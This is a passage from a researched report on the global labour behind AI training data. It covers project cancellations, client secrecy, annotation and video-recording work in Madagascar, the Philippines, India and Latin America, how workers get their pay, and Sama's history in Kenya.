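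A project can end with almost no warning. Mercor paused Katya's project after she had worked on it for two days, and a supervisor announced a few days later that it was over. She had planned to use the money for a deposit on a flat. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed. Grace said Meta emptied the task queues at Sama around midnight on the day a Swedish newspaper published an investigation into Meta's smart glasses. Some weeks later, Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies after Meta ended its work there.

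Workers can also lose their jobs because of disputes they have no part in. In June 2025, Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale AI. Google, which reportedly provided about a fifth of Scale's revenue, soon decided to stop working with Scale, apparently because it didn't want a competitor to learn about its plans. In July, Scale announced cuts affecting 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. Scale told SOMO there was no evidence that Meta's investment had affected contributors' earnings or opportunities.

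Google's decision in 2024 to end its contract with Appen is harder to interpret. A year earlier, American workers on the project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it was changing suppliers to become more efficient, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the raise was the reason. Appen, which had been receiving about 30% of its revenue from Google, cut $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 direct employees. Nobody outside the company knows how many of its self-employed workers lost their income.

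When a project changes vendors, its workers sometimes move with it. When Cognizant left Meta's project, it transferred most of its workforce in Hyderabad to another large vendor. Ahmad argues that such transfers rarely improve pay or prospects, because the new vendor usually keeps the same systems of control. In Kenya, by contrast, two moderators who later became union officers lost their jobs when their project moved from Sama to Majorel.

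Vendors bear legal risks too. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Sama told its creditors in a letter that it was winding down.

### How the client stays hidden

Lead firms have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy. Labelled data can reveal what a company plans to build, as Google's departure from Scale AI illustrates. But secrecy also hides who is responsible for working conditions. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which companies supplied annotation for their AI models.

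Confidentiality agreements bind both vendors and workers. Schmidt tried to find out which car makers used which platforms, but no company would confirm anything. His best evidence came from the images, many of which showed streets near the headquarters of German manufacturers. In the African survey, 42 of 63 respondents named strict confidentiality agreements as a problem, and 52 feared reprisals if they spoke up.

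Names and job titles also hide the connection between AI companies and data workers. Scale AI found clients under its own name and workers through a site called Remotasks, while Mighty AI's workers knew it as Spare5. Some African BPO firms call their annotators "customer service representatives". Arends reports that some contracts also pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens, so a worker with a complaint may have to pursue companies with no physical office.

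Grace knew that she was working for Meta, so the secrecy is not complete. But workers who don't know the client can't easily put pressure on it. Ahmad compares data work with the garment industry, where unions have negotiated with suppliers to get dismissed workers reinstated and to address sexual violence. She thinks such agreements are much harder to reach in AI, where unions are weaker and workers often can't tell which companies depend on their labour.

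## Outsourcing along language and colonial ties: Madagascar, the Philippines and India

A French company that buys data work abroad has to explain its labels, settle doubtful cases quickly and trust the supplier to deliver, all of which is easier in French. Madagascar, a French colony until 1960, has many graduates who speak the language and outsourcing firms that have worked for French clients for years. English gives the Philippines, a former American colony, and India, a former British one, the same advantage with a much larger group of buyers. But many former colonies share a language with a rich country and have not become centres of data work. Vendors also need offices, reliable connections, favourable tax rules and experience with foreign clients, which many of them gained by running call centres.

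### Call centres as the forerunner of data work

Call centres had solved most of the practical problems of selling office work across borders before there was much demand for labelled images. They had rooms full of computers, shifts that matched the client's working day, and supervisors who checked each employee's output against the client's targets. A firm with these could also offer annotation without changing much else.

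Casilli and colleagues found that data work reached Madagascar through local businesses that already sold telephone support, remote sales and data entry to foreign clients, most of them French, and then added annotation. En-Contact's *In Madagascar, call centre activity partly spared by protesters* dates content moderation and photo cropping in the country's large outsourcing centres to the early 2000s, well before the deep-learning boom.

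Schooling matters even when workers don't speak to customers. An annotator can outline a car without much French or English, but she still has to follow a long guide and ask about cases it doesn't cover. Work on text or speech requires fluency.

The effect of legal ties is harder to judge. Madagascar's legal system derives from French civil law and India's from English common law, and American law shaped much of Philippine commercial law. Familiar contracts may reassure a foreign client, though nobody seems to have measured this. Differences between the legal systems may matter more. The Conversation's *How low-paid workers in Madagascar power French tech's AI ambitions*, by members of the same research team, points out that Malagasy employment law protects workers much less than French law does. Casilli and colleagues argue that French clients can therefore direct Malagasy workers almost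 like employees without the obligations that French law would impose.

### French start-ups and their contractors in Madagascar

Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli (2023), in *The problem with annotation*, traced two French AI products back to the people who labelled their data. They interviewed 26 data workers and eight employees of the start-ups that sold the products.

One product was a canteen checkout that recognises the dishes on a tray and works out the bill. The canteen operator's photos went to a contractor in Antananarivo, the capital, which employed about 100 people, mostly for two French clients. Annotators marked each dish using the start-up's software. They took difficult cases to a team leader, who could ask the start-up's staff on a shared chat channel. The staff then revised the annotation guide. When diners began leaving phones on their trays, for example, the start-up asked the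 annotators to mark the phones so that it could blur them.

The start-up had considered Amazon's platform but thought the quality was poor. Its chief executive preferred a contractor because he could keep a hold on people he called "almost-employees". Annotation made up 1% to 5% of a project's cost, so doubling the annotators' pay would have raised the total by 5% at most.

Shops bought the other product to detect theft automatically. Annotators received six- to eight-second clips from shop cameras and had less than a minute to decide whether each showed a theft. They worked in shifts, including nights and weekends, and shop staff got an alert when an annotator saw something suspicious. Le Ludec and colleagues concluded that the annotators were watching customers almost live and doing a job that the start-up advertised as automatic. They suspected that the software only picked out human figures.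 The start-up also used a vendor in Indonesia, a former Dutch colony where few people speak French. A French company can apparently manage without a shared language, at least when the task is mostly visual.

The wider project covered ten Malagasy companies. The researchers interviewed 147 workers and managers and gave questionnaires to 296 workers. About two thirds of the workers were men, and nearly nine in ten were under 35. Casilli and colleagues write that three quarters had degrees. The Conversation describes the same group as having at least some higher education, which would include people who left before graduating.

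Most of these workers earned between €96 and €126 a month. About half of their pay was a performance bonus, so their income could vary considerably from month to month. Employees of registered companies usually had permanent contracts and earned more than people in the informal economy, but still found it hard to save or support a family in the capital.

Team supervisors, who were usually Malagasy, earned eight to ten times as much as the workers. Few posts above that level were open to local staff, because French clients gave most middle-management jobs to their own employees in France or to expatriates in Antananarivo. Workers often moved sideways instead, for example from annotation to content moderation.

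The sample has some weaknesses. One start-up introduced the researchers to its contractor, and a French AI company helped pay the interviewees. Companies with more to hide may well have stayed out of the study.

A later press investigation also traced many French companies' data work to Madagascar. For the Pulitzer Center's *Workplace Surveillance* (2025), a journalist searched a list of 771 French AI start-ups and found about 30 that analysed images or video. Veesion, one of the companies whose data work was traced to Madagascar, sells theft-detection software that France's highest administrative court ruled illegal in June 2024. The journalist also visited TelesourcIA, an annotation company founded in 2015 that can employ up to 300 people. According to En-Contact, it is one of the few large vendors in Antananarivo without a French owner.

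French ownership is partly a result of tax policy. In 1989 Madagascar created tax-free zones to attract textile manufacturers, and French digital-publishing companies began to use them in the early 1990s. Of the 48 digital-service companies in the zones at the time of the study, 26 had French owners and nine had Malagasy owners. Colonial history helps to explain why so many of the investors were French and why they could hire French-speaking graduates, but not why they arrived three decades after independence. Tax policy helps to explain the timing, because the government had just made exporting much more profitable.

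Many people in Madagascar can't work from home because internet access is poor, so the international platforms that are popular in Venezuela and Brazil have spread less there. Small companies provide the computers and connections instead.

Madagascar's outsourcing sector is still small. Zama (2026), a Malagasy diaspora organisation, counts about 200 firms and 15,000 jobs, including call centres, and warns that AI is already taking over the simpler work.

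### The Philippines, from American schools to Remotasks

The United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898 and made English the language of the public schools. After independence in 1946, English remained the main language of universities, courts and large companies.

Call centres came to the Philippines much later, mostly from the late 1990s. By then international calls were cheap, and a 1995 law offered tax breaks to exporters in special zones. The government later extended the tax breaks to office buildings that housed call centres. Colonial schooling can't explain this timing, but it strongly influenced which clients came. By industry counts, the Philippines overtook India in call-centre work around 2010, although India had more English speakers. American companies often preferred Filipino staff because they were familiar with American speech and culture.

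The researcher Jan Padios uses the term "colonial recall" to describe former colonies supplying business services to the countries that once ruled them. The Philippine outsourcing industry expects revenue of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion in 2028, Quiambao (2026) reports in *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*. But the World Bank says AI could put pressure on the industry's routine work, according to the Asian Journal's *AI could lift productivity but pressure routine BPO work, World Bank says* (2026).

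Remotasks, Scale AI's platform for finding workers, drew on the same English-speaking population without needing a call centre. In *Behind the AI boom, an army of workers in 'digital sweatshops'*, Tan and Cabato (2023) describe young people in Cagayan de Oro, a city in the southern Philippines, who labelled data in internet cafes, crowded offices and their own homes. Former employees estimated that at least 10,000 Filipinos worked on the platform. The two Washington Post reporters interviewed 36 current and former workers and examined internal messages and payment records.

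The workers' main complaint was that Remotasks delayed, reduced or cancelled payments and gave them few ways to object. The Tynan Files, a newsletter that quotes the investigation at length, reports that some workers could at first earn $200 a week. But in 2021, pay on some projects fell from $10 a task to less than one cent.

Scale AI says it pays living wages, but Outsource Accelerator's *Outsourced Filipino AI workers exploited in 'digital sweatshops'* reports that workers on its platform often earned less than the Philippine minimum wage of $6 to $10 a day. One worker, Charisse, told Tan and Cabato that she received 30 cents for four hours' work. Half a day at the minimum wage would have paid $3 to $5. Her case may be extreme, but a company can pay a living wage on average while some workers earn almost nothing.

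Philippine officials said they were alarmed but unsure how to regulate the platform. The head of the technology department told The Washington Post (2023) that annotation was an "informal sector" without protective rules. The government had spent years attracting outsourcing companies that had offices and payrolls, and its rules did not fit a website that treated workers as self-employed.

Pay fell at around the time Remotasks expanded to India and Venezuela. The timing doesn't prove that competition from those countries caused the drop. But it fits the view that English and American schooling helped Filipinos get data work without protecting them once Scale AI could find cheaper labour elsewhere. Venezuelans could label road images even though few of them grew up with English.

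Some accounts of the investigation give a doubtful figure of more than two million Filipinos doing online piecework of this kind. An international economist quoted in Newsbytes.PH's *PH needs better data to track workers behind AI boom, says economist* (2026) says the country still lacks the labour-market data to identify the workers who support AI.

### India supplies both annotators and engineers

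British rule made English the language of India's universities and higher courts, and both kept it after independence in 1947. Most of the institutions that made India a technology exporter came later. The government founded the Indian Institutes of Technology to train engineers, and from 1991 its software parks offered exporters tax exemptions and satellite links. American companies could then hire programmers in cities such as Bangalore, where business process outsourcing (BPO) firms also answered their customers' calls.

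English made both kinds of work possible. Emigration, rather than colonial history, helps explain why India's largest customer is the United States, which never ruled it. Ravi Shankar, the head of the data company Objectways, grew up in Karur, a textile city in the southern state of Tamil Nadu, and moved to Arizona decades ago. He now sells the work of people in his home town to companies in the United States and elsewhere.

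Objectways is one of Karur's largest white-collar employers, according to NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), and runs its own generators because the power supply is unreliable. Other vendors, including Data Futures in Bangalore, have also moved annotation out of big cities, where rents and wages are higher. Some centres recruit mainly women. iMerit, an annotation company with offices in India and the United States, opened one in Metiabruz, a largely Muslim part of Kolkata where many women could not easily travel to work elsewhere in the city.

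Some of India's technical graduates do data work for foreign companies instead of becoming engineers. OVR News' *Indian Workers Fuel AI Training* (2026) describes Rampreet, a 23-year-old computer science graduate who checked AI answers to mathematical questions for Mercor. The company had advertised about $100 an hour, but he earned roughly $280 a month.

### Filming chores and steering robots

Robots need examples of physical movement, and the internet has few suitable ones. Developers can have a person steer a robot by remote control, which produces good data but is expensive, or train robots in computer simulations, which don't capture weight and texture accurately. A cheaper source is "egocentric" video, which workers record with head-mounted cameras while they use their hands.

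India has become one of the main places to record videos of housework for data firms. Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026) describes Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, a housewife in Chennai who earns 250 rupees, just over two dollars, for each hour of video she makes of herself doing housework. In an Objectways studio in Karur, Rani N., a 21-year-old engineering graduate, films herself folding towels in a model flat. She records about 90 four-minute videos a day, or six hours of footage. Data firms also use subcontractors. One company in Andhra Pradesh sells recordings by its 2,000 contributors to Objectways and about a dozen other firms.

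The buyers probably pay far more than the people on camera receive. Scroll.in's *How Big Tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* cites an estimate that robotics laboratories will spend $1.5 billion to $50 billion on 100 million to one billion hours of such video over the next two to three years. If the low spending figure corresponds to the low number of hours, and the high figure to the high number, the laboratories would pay $15 to $50 an hour. The estimate is very rough, and the money must also cover equipment, checking and profit.

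Some factory workers received no extra pay. In spring 2026, a start-up called Egolab put head cameras on garment workers at two factories near Delhi. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) is based on interviews with 20 of them, who said they got a carton of mango drink. Judging by the wages and hours reported in the two articles, the workers at one factory earned less than 100 rupees an hour, so the home rate of 250 rupees would have more than doubled their pay while they were filming.

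Egolab states in its sales documents that workers volunteer and can withdraw at any time. Workers at the larger factory, owned by Pearl Global, told Scroll.in that nobody had asked for their consent, and that visiting executives had said the cameras were there to monitor their shifts. An Egolab manager replied that the company had obtained consent "in our own way" but didn't explain how. In return for access, Egolab offered factory owners an analysis of how long their employees were idle and whom they talked to. GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation* summarises a Guardian investigation that found factories also received payment for taking part.

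The workers guessed what the cameras were for and resisted. Some opened them and watched the recordings on their phones, while others kept taking them off. A manager at the smaller factory said that nobody wore one for a full shift, and the filming stopped after about two weeks. The law offered the workers little help, since the consent rules in India's data protection act do not take effect until mid-2027, and Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute argues that footage of anonymous hands may fall outside the act even then. India has since begun to examine these practices, according to the OECD's *India Probes AI Data Collection Practices Amid Privacy Concerns* (2026).

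Most of the Pearl Global workers whom Scroll.in met came from villages in Bihar or West Bengal. They were Muslims, Dalits (members of castes once treated as untouchable) or members of other disadvantaged castes. Inequality within India therefore helped to determine who wore the cameras. Two Indian teenagers founded Egolab, but an American start-up, Build AI, bought it within about two months.

Colonial language ties matter less for this work than for annotation, because people can film their hands without knowing English. NPR attributes India's role to its large population, relatively low wages and openness to new technology. Zhou (2026) reports in *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* that Chinese robot companies have also found people to record similar data. Some filming has to take place where the customers live. Objectways pays Americans to record their housework because a robot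 that has learned to grip India's steel plates might break a ceramic one.

Manish Agarwal, who runs another Indian data company, Humyn Labs, imagines a welder in India managing a robot in Prague. In Manila's financial district, about 60 employees of Astro Robotics already do similar work, monitoring robots that restock shelves in more than 300 Japanese convenience stores, according to Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*. When a robot drops a can, an operator puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to pick it up.

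Japan has too few workers but has resisted large-scale immigration. The Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) explains how Astro Robotics and its Japanese partner, Telexistence, set out to supply labour without moving anyone across a border. English-language schooling has little to do with this arrangement, and Japan occupied the Philippines only briefly, during the Second World War. The Philippines offered low wages and, after two decades of call centres, many people used to working at night for customers abroad. Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* puts the operators' pay at $250 to $315 a month. They step in about 4% of the time, and their work also helps to train software that should eventually run the robots without them.

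## Recruitment through platforms in countries in economic trouble: Venezuela, Brazil, Argentina and Egypt

Venezuela became one of the world's main sources of data work around 2018, although it had few English speakers and no outsourcing industry comparable to India's or the Philippines'. But it had hyperinflation, many graduates, and homes with computers and internet connections. Platforms could recruit Venezuelans without opening an office there or finding a local vendor.

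Researchers first noticed this pattern in web traffic. In the interview *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026), Posada, a sociologist, recalls a conference where Florian Schmidt, who studied the labelling of road images, showed that data-work sites were getting many visits from Venezuela. Schmidt didn't know why, and Posada, then a doctoral student looking for a topic, decided to find out.

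### Why a currency collapse produces data workers

Oil provided 99% of Venezuela's export earnings, so the fall in oil prices in 2014 damaged the whole economy. Political instability, corruption and international sanctions made the crisis worse, and inflation reached 130,000% in 2018. For *Deeply Embedded Wages*, Posada (2024) interviewed 38 Venezuelan data workers, mostly about how they got paid. One of them, Enrique, said that his spouse earned seven million bolivars a month when a dollar cost three million. Her wage was worth about $2.30, enough for two bags of maize flour.

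Payment in dollars protected Venezuelan workers from inflation, because dollars kept their value until workers needed to spend them. Platform rates also did not depend on Venezuelan wages.

Many Venezuelans could start data work quickly because, during the oil boom, the government had widened access to education, handed out computers or sold them cheaply, and subsidised electricity and internet access. Power cuts were common and connections slow, but people could still label images. Olivia, a petroleum engineer, had tried data-work platforms as a student in 2016. When the state oil company laid her off during the pandemic, platform work became her main job.

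In *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (MIT Technology Review, 2022), Schmidt attributed Venezuela's role in labelling road images to its poverty and good infrastructure, and thought another country in crisis could one day take its place.

### The rise and fall of Remotasks Plus

Schmidt estimated that by mid-2018, 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with two platforms, Hive Micro and Spare5, and made up 75% of the workforce on each. This estimate counts registrations rather than active workers.

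Scale AI at first recruited Filipinos and Kenyans for Remotasks. In 2019 it began recruiting Venezuelans through referral codes and social media advertisements, mainly to label three-dimensional laser scans. Later that year Uber bought the company behind Spare5 and restricted access to the site, and many Spare5 workers moved to Remotasks.

In early 2020, Scale invited Venezuelans to join Remotasks Plus, a programme that offered training, bonuses and a minimum hourly wage. Scale presented it as a way to help people through the country's crisis. The pandemic began within weeks, and membership grew quickly.

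According to MIT Technology Review, workers soon found that the system undercounted their hours. A few months later, Scale stopped paying for any time beyond 60 hours a week. It cut bonuses at the start of 2021 and closed the programme in April, telling members it had been an experiment. Many said they never received their final payment. Scale replied that its records showed no outstanding payments, although one worker had screenshots of an eight-month dispute that customer service closed without paying her.

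Scale said its Venezuelan workers earned a little more than 90 cents an hour on average. A Venezuelan reporter who tested the platform earned 11 cents in two hours, including time spent on a tutorial. She was a beginner, so her result doesn't disprove the average, but it shows how little a new worker could earn.

*Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) describes how one family experienced these changes. María and Rogelio had emigrated to Colombia, where she worked in a nail salon and he sold goods in the street. The pandemic ended both jobs, and they returned to Venezuela with their two children. Their school-age son was the first to try Hive, on an old computer that the government had once given to schoolchildren, and he earned 18 cents. Soon the children were labelling roads, María was identifying supermarket products and Rogelio was labelling items in warehouses. The most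 they earned in one day was $20, in December 2020.

Within months, Hive's best-paid task had disappeared and Remotasks had ended its hourly wage. By summer 2021, the family was earning less than $5 a week on Hive, the minimum needed to withdraw any money. They told Posada that they were grateful for what the platforms had once provided but could no longer live on what they earned there.

### Venezuelan migrants in Colombia

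Many Venezuelans continued to do data work after leaving the country. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya trained as an oil engineer and joined Appen as a student. In 2019 she moved to Colombia and worked in call centres until severe diabetes made it hard to leave home. Appen initially paid her about as much as the call centre had, roughly $70 a week. Later she earned $6 to $8 in some weeks, less than the $10 minimum for a withdrawal. Occasionally a good task brought in $300 in a few hours. Because such tasks could disappear within seconds, she used an alarm that woke her at night when one appeared.

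In 2023 Fuentes was earning $200 to $300 a month from several platforms, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Venezuelan migrants paid incredibly low wages to train generative AI algorithms*. Colombia's minimum wage was then $209. She told AFP (2025) that one company had failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work after updating its payroll software. Several news organisations have interviewed her. Their articles describe one migrant's experience in detail but do not show how common it is.

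Some companies specifically recruit migrants. DignifAI, an American company operating in Colombia, mainly employs Venezuelans and Colombians who used to live in Venezuela. Its head of operations said it paid $2 to $20 an hour, depending on the task, and offered psychological support but no social benefits (Botero Castro, López Molina and Sanabria Restrepo, *Latin America*, 2023). One employee, a former language and literature teacher, was satisfied with her four-hour days and became a supervisor within a few months. DignifAI seems to have offered better terms than the open platforms, though the evidence comes only from one manager and one employee.

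### Is AI replacing the work?

By 2025, Fuentes was competing with thousands of others for tasks that paid 5 to 25 cents. Rest of World's *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them* quotes workers and researchers who blame generative AI for making this work scarce and badly paid. INET's commentary *Venezuela* explains that AI developers can now generate some of their own training data, so they buy fewer simple labels and more specialised evaluation.

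The decline in work for Venezuelans began before generative AI became widely used. Tasks on Appen started to run out in 2020, as more people joined, and Remotasks Plus closed 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Clients and platforms also became less willing to use Venezuelans. Tubaro and colleagues found that one platform gave them access to only 10% of the tasks in international projects, partly to make the workforce more diverse and partly because it considered their work unsatisfactory. Remotasks was recruiting in other regions, and the Venezuelan share of its logins was falling by 2022. AI has probably added to these pressures, but nobody has measured how many of the lost tasks it now does.

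### Turning platform earnings into spending money

Workers in the United States can have their earnings sent to a bank account, but Venezuelan workers often need several intermediaries to turn theirs into money they can spend. Posada traced these payments on three platforms, mostly in 2021.

The platform first sends digital dollars to the worker's account at PayPal or AirTM, a Mexican payment company. Workers have to prove their identity, for example by uploading a document. AirTM also requires a selfie, which software compares with the document. Many workers then move the money to another electronic wallet, such as Binance, which charges less for everyday transfers. Finally, they sell some of it to a local broker for bolivars. They check the unofficial exchange rate on Instagram accounts that update it twice a day, and often find brokers through private chat groups whose members recommend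 ones they trust.

| Intermediary | What it does | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| PayPal | Receives dollars from the platform | 0.89% of a small transfer, more than 5% of $100 |
| AirTM | Receives dollars from the platform and matches users who want to exchange them | 1.25% |
| Other electronic wallets | Hold digital dollars or cryptocurrency | Lower transfer fees |
| Private chat groups | Recommend brokers and warn about fraud | A small membership fee in some groups |
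| Local brokers | Exchange digital money for bolivars | A fee, amount unreported |

At PayPal's June 2021 rates, a worker moving $100 would have lost more than $5 in fees, compared with $1.25 at AirTM. Workers could not choose the cheaper service because the data-work platform decided which one to use. The total cost is unknown without the brokers' fees.

Some people can't open these accounts. Andrés, who had no passport, used a wallet in his cousin's name, which gave his cousin legal control over his earnings. Workers also worried about fraud, and some had heard of colleagues who had to pay extortionists.

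The same accounts let workers save outside the bolivar, which was useful to those without foreign bank accounts. Some workers also invested in cryptocurrency. One of them, Eduardo, put in $50, half a month's earnings, which doubled before he lost much of the gain in 2021. Posada argues that workers avoided the bolivar only by depending on foreign companies that could change their fees and rules at will.

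In Argentina, workers can benefit from exchanging their earnings informally. The government restricted purchases of foreign currency and kept the official price of a dollar low. In 2022, the price on one of the main parallel markets was on average 98% higher, so a worker who used digital wallets and informal dealers could get about twice as many pesos as someone who exchanged the same earnings at the official rate.

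Egyptian workers also described long delays in getting paid. One participant in a focus group for *Data Work in Egypt* said that pay for tasks on Microsoft's platform stayed with a vendor, Clickworker, for 39 days before reaching PayPal. He then waited until the start of the next month to receive it on a card from the Egyptian post office, because the banks he had contacted no longer dealt with PayPal. In the survey, 120 respondents said they used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to transfer their earnings.

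### Who does the work in Venezuela, Argentina, Brazil and Egypt

The best comparison of Latin American data workers is *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, by Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025). They posted a questionnaire as a paid task on Microworkers, an American platform, and collected answers from 214 people in Venezuela, 220 in Argentina and 477 in Brazil. Some Spanish-language answers came from a second platform, Clickworker. *Data Work in Egypt* used the same two platforms to survey Egyptians in 2024.

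| | Venezuela | Argentina | Brazil | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete questionnaires | 214 | 220 | 477 | 639 |
| Years of survey | 2020–22 | 2020–22 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Women | 36% | 30% | 64% | 24% |
| University degree | 63% | 41% | 43% | At least 70% |
| Data work is main source of income | 75% | 31% | 34% | Not comparable |
| Average monthly earnings from data work | $70 | $83 | $112 | $59 |
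| Use earnings mainly for necessities | 68% | 20% | 34% | Not comparable |

None of these samples represents all data workers in a country. The surveys also missed people who used only Appen or Remotasks. But the researchers recruited people in much the same way in each country, so large differences between the countries probably reflect real differences among the users of these platforms.

Venezuelans depended most on the work. More than half did over 20 tasks a month, compared with about a fifth of Argentines and a tenth of Brazilians. Many had degrees in engineering or computing. They used their technical skills more to get around obstacles than to do the tasks themselves, for example by writing small programs to work faster. Some hid their location to get tasks reserved for other countries, which most platforms forbid. Tubaro and colleagues call this a "virtual brain drain", because scarce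 engineers spent their time labelling data for foreign companies without leaving home. Women with care duties had less time for all this and tended to fall behind.

Argentina also had high inflation, but most of its data workers had other sources of income. Half had a salaried job or worked for themselves outside the platforms. Registered employees earned $614 a month on average in 2022, so $83 from data work could not replace a job. More than half of the workers mainly saved the money, since dollars held their value better than pesos. Most were young men, who are the Argentines most likely to use online investment platforms.

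Brazil's economy was more stable, which shows that a large supply of data workers doesn't require a currency crisis. Most of its data workers had weak positions in the job market. Women made up almost three quarters of those with no other work. Almost two thirds of the women cared for children, and the women spent nearly 40% more time on housework and care than the men. They often logged in for short periods during the day, while men typically worked for longer after their main job. Women earned slightly more than men on the platforms, partly because they logged in more often.

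Mushro (2025) surveyed 30 annotators in Latin America for *From Double to Triple Burden*. Most respondents were women, both overall and among those from Spanish-speaking countries. Mushro works with an annotation company and found participants partly through informal chat groups. Her sample is too small to refute the larger surveys, but it suggests that the share of women depends heavily on where researchers find respondents.

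The Egyptian workers were similar to the Venezuelans in sex and education. Three quarters said they needed platform earnings to pay their bills. This is weaker dependence than having no other main income, and nearly half had another job. They spent about 12 hours a week on the platforms. Some of the report's earnings figures are hard to reconcile, since it gives an average of $59 a month but also averages of $49 for women and $54 for men over three months.

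The Egyptian pound lost about a third of its value against the dollar in March 2024, two months before the survey began. Most respondents had used their platforms for less than seven months, so the devaluation may have led some of them to join. However, high turnover could also explain why most were recent users, and there is no earlier Egyptian survey for comparison.

Latin America provides better evidence that crises keep people in data work. When Tubaro and colleagues surveyed Microworkers users again in spring 2022, many had left since the first survey. Fewer had left in Venezuela, and especially in Argentina, than in the rest of the region. The researchers conclude that pandemic restrictions had pushed people into data work across Latin America, and that economic trouble kept them doing it in these two countries.

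### Better paid than local jobs, but hard to refuse

The platforms often paid more than local work, which is the main argument in their favour. Allan González, who labelled street images for Spare5 from 2019, told Botero Castro and colleagues that he could earn in a day what others earned in a month, about $30. He also called the work "a bit like slave labor". Casilli and colleagues found that platforms gave Venezuelans higher and steadier incomes than local jobs.

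Venezuelan platform workers earned an average of $70 a month. This was several times the country's minimum wage in 2021, which was below $20, but only about half the average wage of $138 that Tubaro and colleagues cite for a slightly later period. Platforms were therefore most attractive to people who would otherwise have had no job or earned only the minimum wage, as many public employees did. Egyptian platform workers made $1.22 an hour, slightly more than the national average of $1.01, but didn't work enough hours to earn even half the monthly minimum wage.

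Critics reply that a job can be better than the alternatives and still leave workers with little power to resist when the terms get worse. Two thirds of workers spend their earnings mainly on necessities, so few can afford to stop working in protest. Venezuelans had a reputation for accepting even the worst-paid tasks, such as solving CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to block bots, for $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand. In *Platform Extractivism*, a 2026 interview with Democracy Now!, Posada said that some data work paid as little as 50 cents an hour.

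Platforms could also punish people who complained. Ricardo Huggines, a former computer engineer, said Remotasks removed him from its Plus programme because he objected to lower pay and heavier workloads. Scale said it removes people for reasons such as poor performance or fraud. When North African workers protested against pay cuts of more than a third, the company threatened to ban anyone who took part in "revolutions and protests". On Appen, workers with suspended accounts lost access to earnings they had not withdrawn. Fuentes needed months to reverse a suspension that the company admitted was a mistake.

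Pay may have fallen for reasons other than dependence. So many people joined that rates would have come under pressure even if all of them had had other income. Workers in Venezuela and North Africa suspected that Scale treated them worse than it treated Filipinos, but Filipinos reported severe pay cuts too. Scale said it set pay by project, not by country. The evidence supports only the conclusion that dependence made it harder for workers to leave or protest once pay fell.

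Venezuelans responded mainly by helping one another. They joined online groups more often than workers from any other country in the Latin American survey. *Uninvited Protagonists* (Torres Cierpe and Tubaro, 2025) treats such cooperation as a form of power that workers have despite the competition. Fuentes belonged to a group whose members sent each other links to tasks, so that one person could claim work that Appen had offered to another. The group also kept a list of clients who rejected too much work. These methods raised members' incomes but could not change the rates or stop a platform from leaving. Remotasks, which had advertised heavily to Kenyans while its Venezuelan share declined, cut off workers in Kenya in March 2024. They told AFP they were still owed money. Remotasks' parent company said it had paid for all completed work and had closed the accounts because the workers broke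 its rules.

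## Sama in Kenya, from anti-poverty project to liquidation

Sama gave its Kenyan workers desks, supervisors and employment contracts, and presented the jobs as a way out of poverty, whereas Remotasks dealt with Kenyans only through a website and could leave by closing their accounts. But Sama also depended on foreign clients, and in April 2026 it announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after losing one of them. By November it was in liquidation.

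### A charity that sold outsourcing

Leila Janah, an American entrepreneur, founded Sama in San Francisco in 2008 as a non-profit called Samasource. She argued that poor people lacked paid work more than ability. Western companies were already sending routine digital tasks abroad, and Samasource set out to bring some of this work to people in poor neighbourhoods. It split large projects into pieces that someone with basic English could do after a few weeks' training. Janah called this "microwork".

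Outsourcing meant to give poor or excluded people paid work became known as impact sourcing. It differs from ordinary outsourcing mainly in whom the vendor hires and trains. The client buys the same labels either way, so it has little reason to pay more for them.

Large donors liked the idea, as Vota (2026) recounts in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*. Vota writes about technology in poorer countries and recommended this kind of work in 2011. In 2013, the Rockefeller Foundation pledged nearly $100 million to a digital jobs programme in six African countries, partly to expand impact sourcing. The foundation also gave about $1.6 million to Samasource's work in Kenya between 2009 and 2015.

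Samasource said in 2017 that donors had heavily subsidised it for eight years. Clients' fees apparently did not cover the full cost of finding and training people with little experience. Clients told researchers from Banyan Global, a consultancy, that the social impact was "the cherry on top".

A subsidy could still be worthwhile if the job led to a better one. Samasource wanted workers to move on within two years and make room for new recruits. It said workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years, and a case study of the company reported that 85% of former workers were still working or studying.

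These claims relied on weak follow-up data. The research organisation ImpactMatters audited Samasource in 2016 and found that only 32% of the former workers in the sample had completed the company's survey. The 85% figure came from a survey of the same design. If 32% of a sample respond and 85% of them are working or studying, only about 27% of the sample is known to be doing either. People who have done well may also be more willing to answer. A later randomised trial provided much stronger evidence that a job at Sama raised earnings, at least for applicants who were referred to one in the trial.

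By 2020, the average Sama annotator stayed for 25 months, close to the two-year target. This figure doesn't show whether people left for better jobs or because their contracts had ended.

In 2019, Samasource became a for-profit business, with the original non-profit as a shareholder, and raised $14.8 million from investors. Janah died in January 2020 and Wendy Gonzalez took over as chief executive. The company shortened its name to Sama in 2021 and called itself an "ethical AI company".

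Samasource began to depend on a very large client before it had shareholders to satisfy, so the timing doesn't fit well with blaming its change of legal form for what happened later. According to Vota, Facebook, now called Meta, first hired Samasource to label data in 2017, when Samasource was still a non-profit. About 1,500 people worked on that project. The later need to earn a return may still have made it harder for the company to turn work down.

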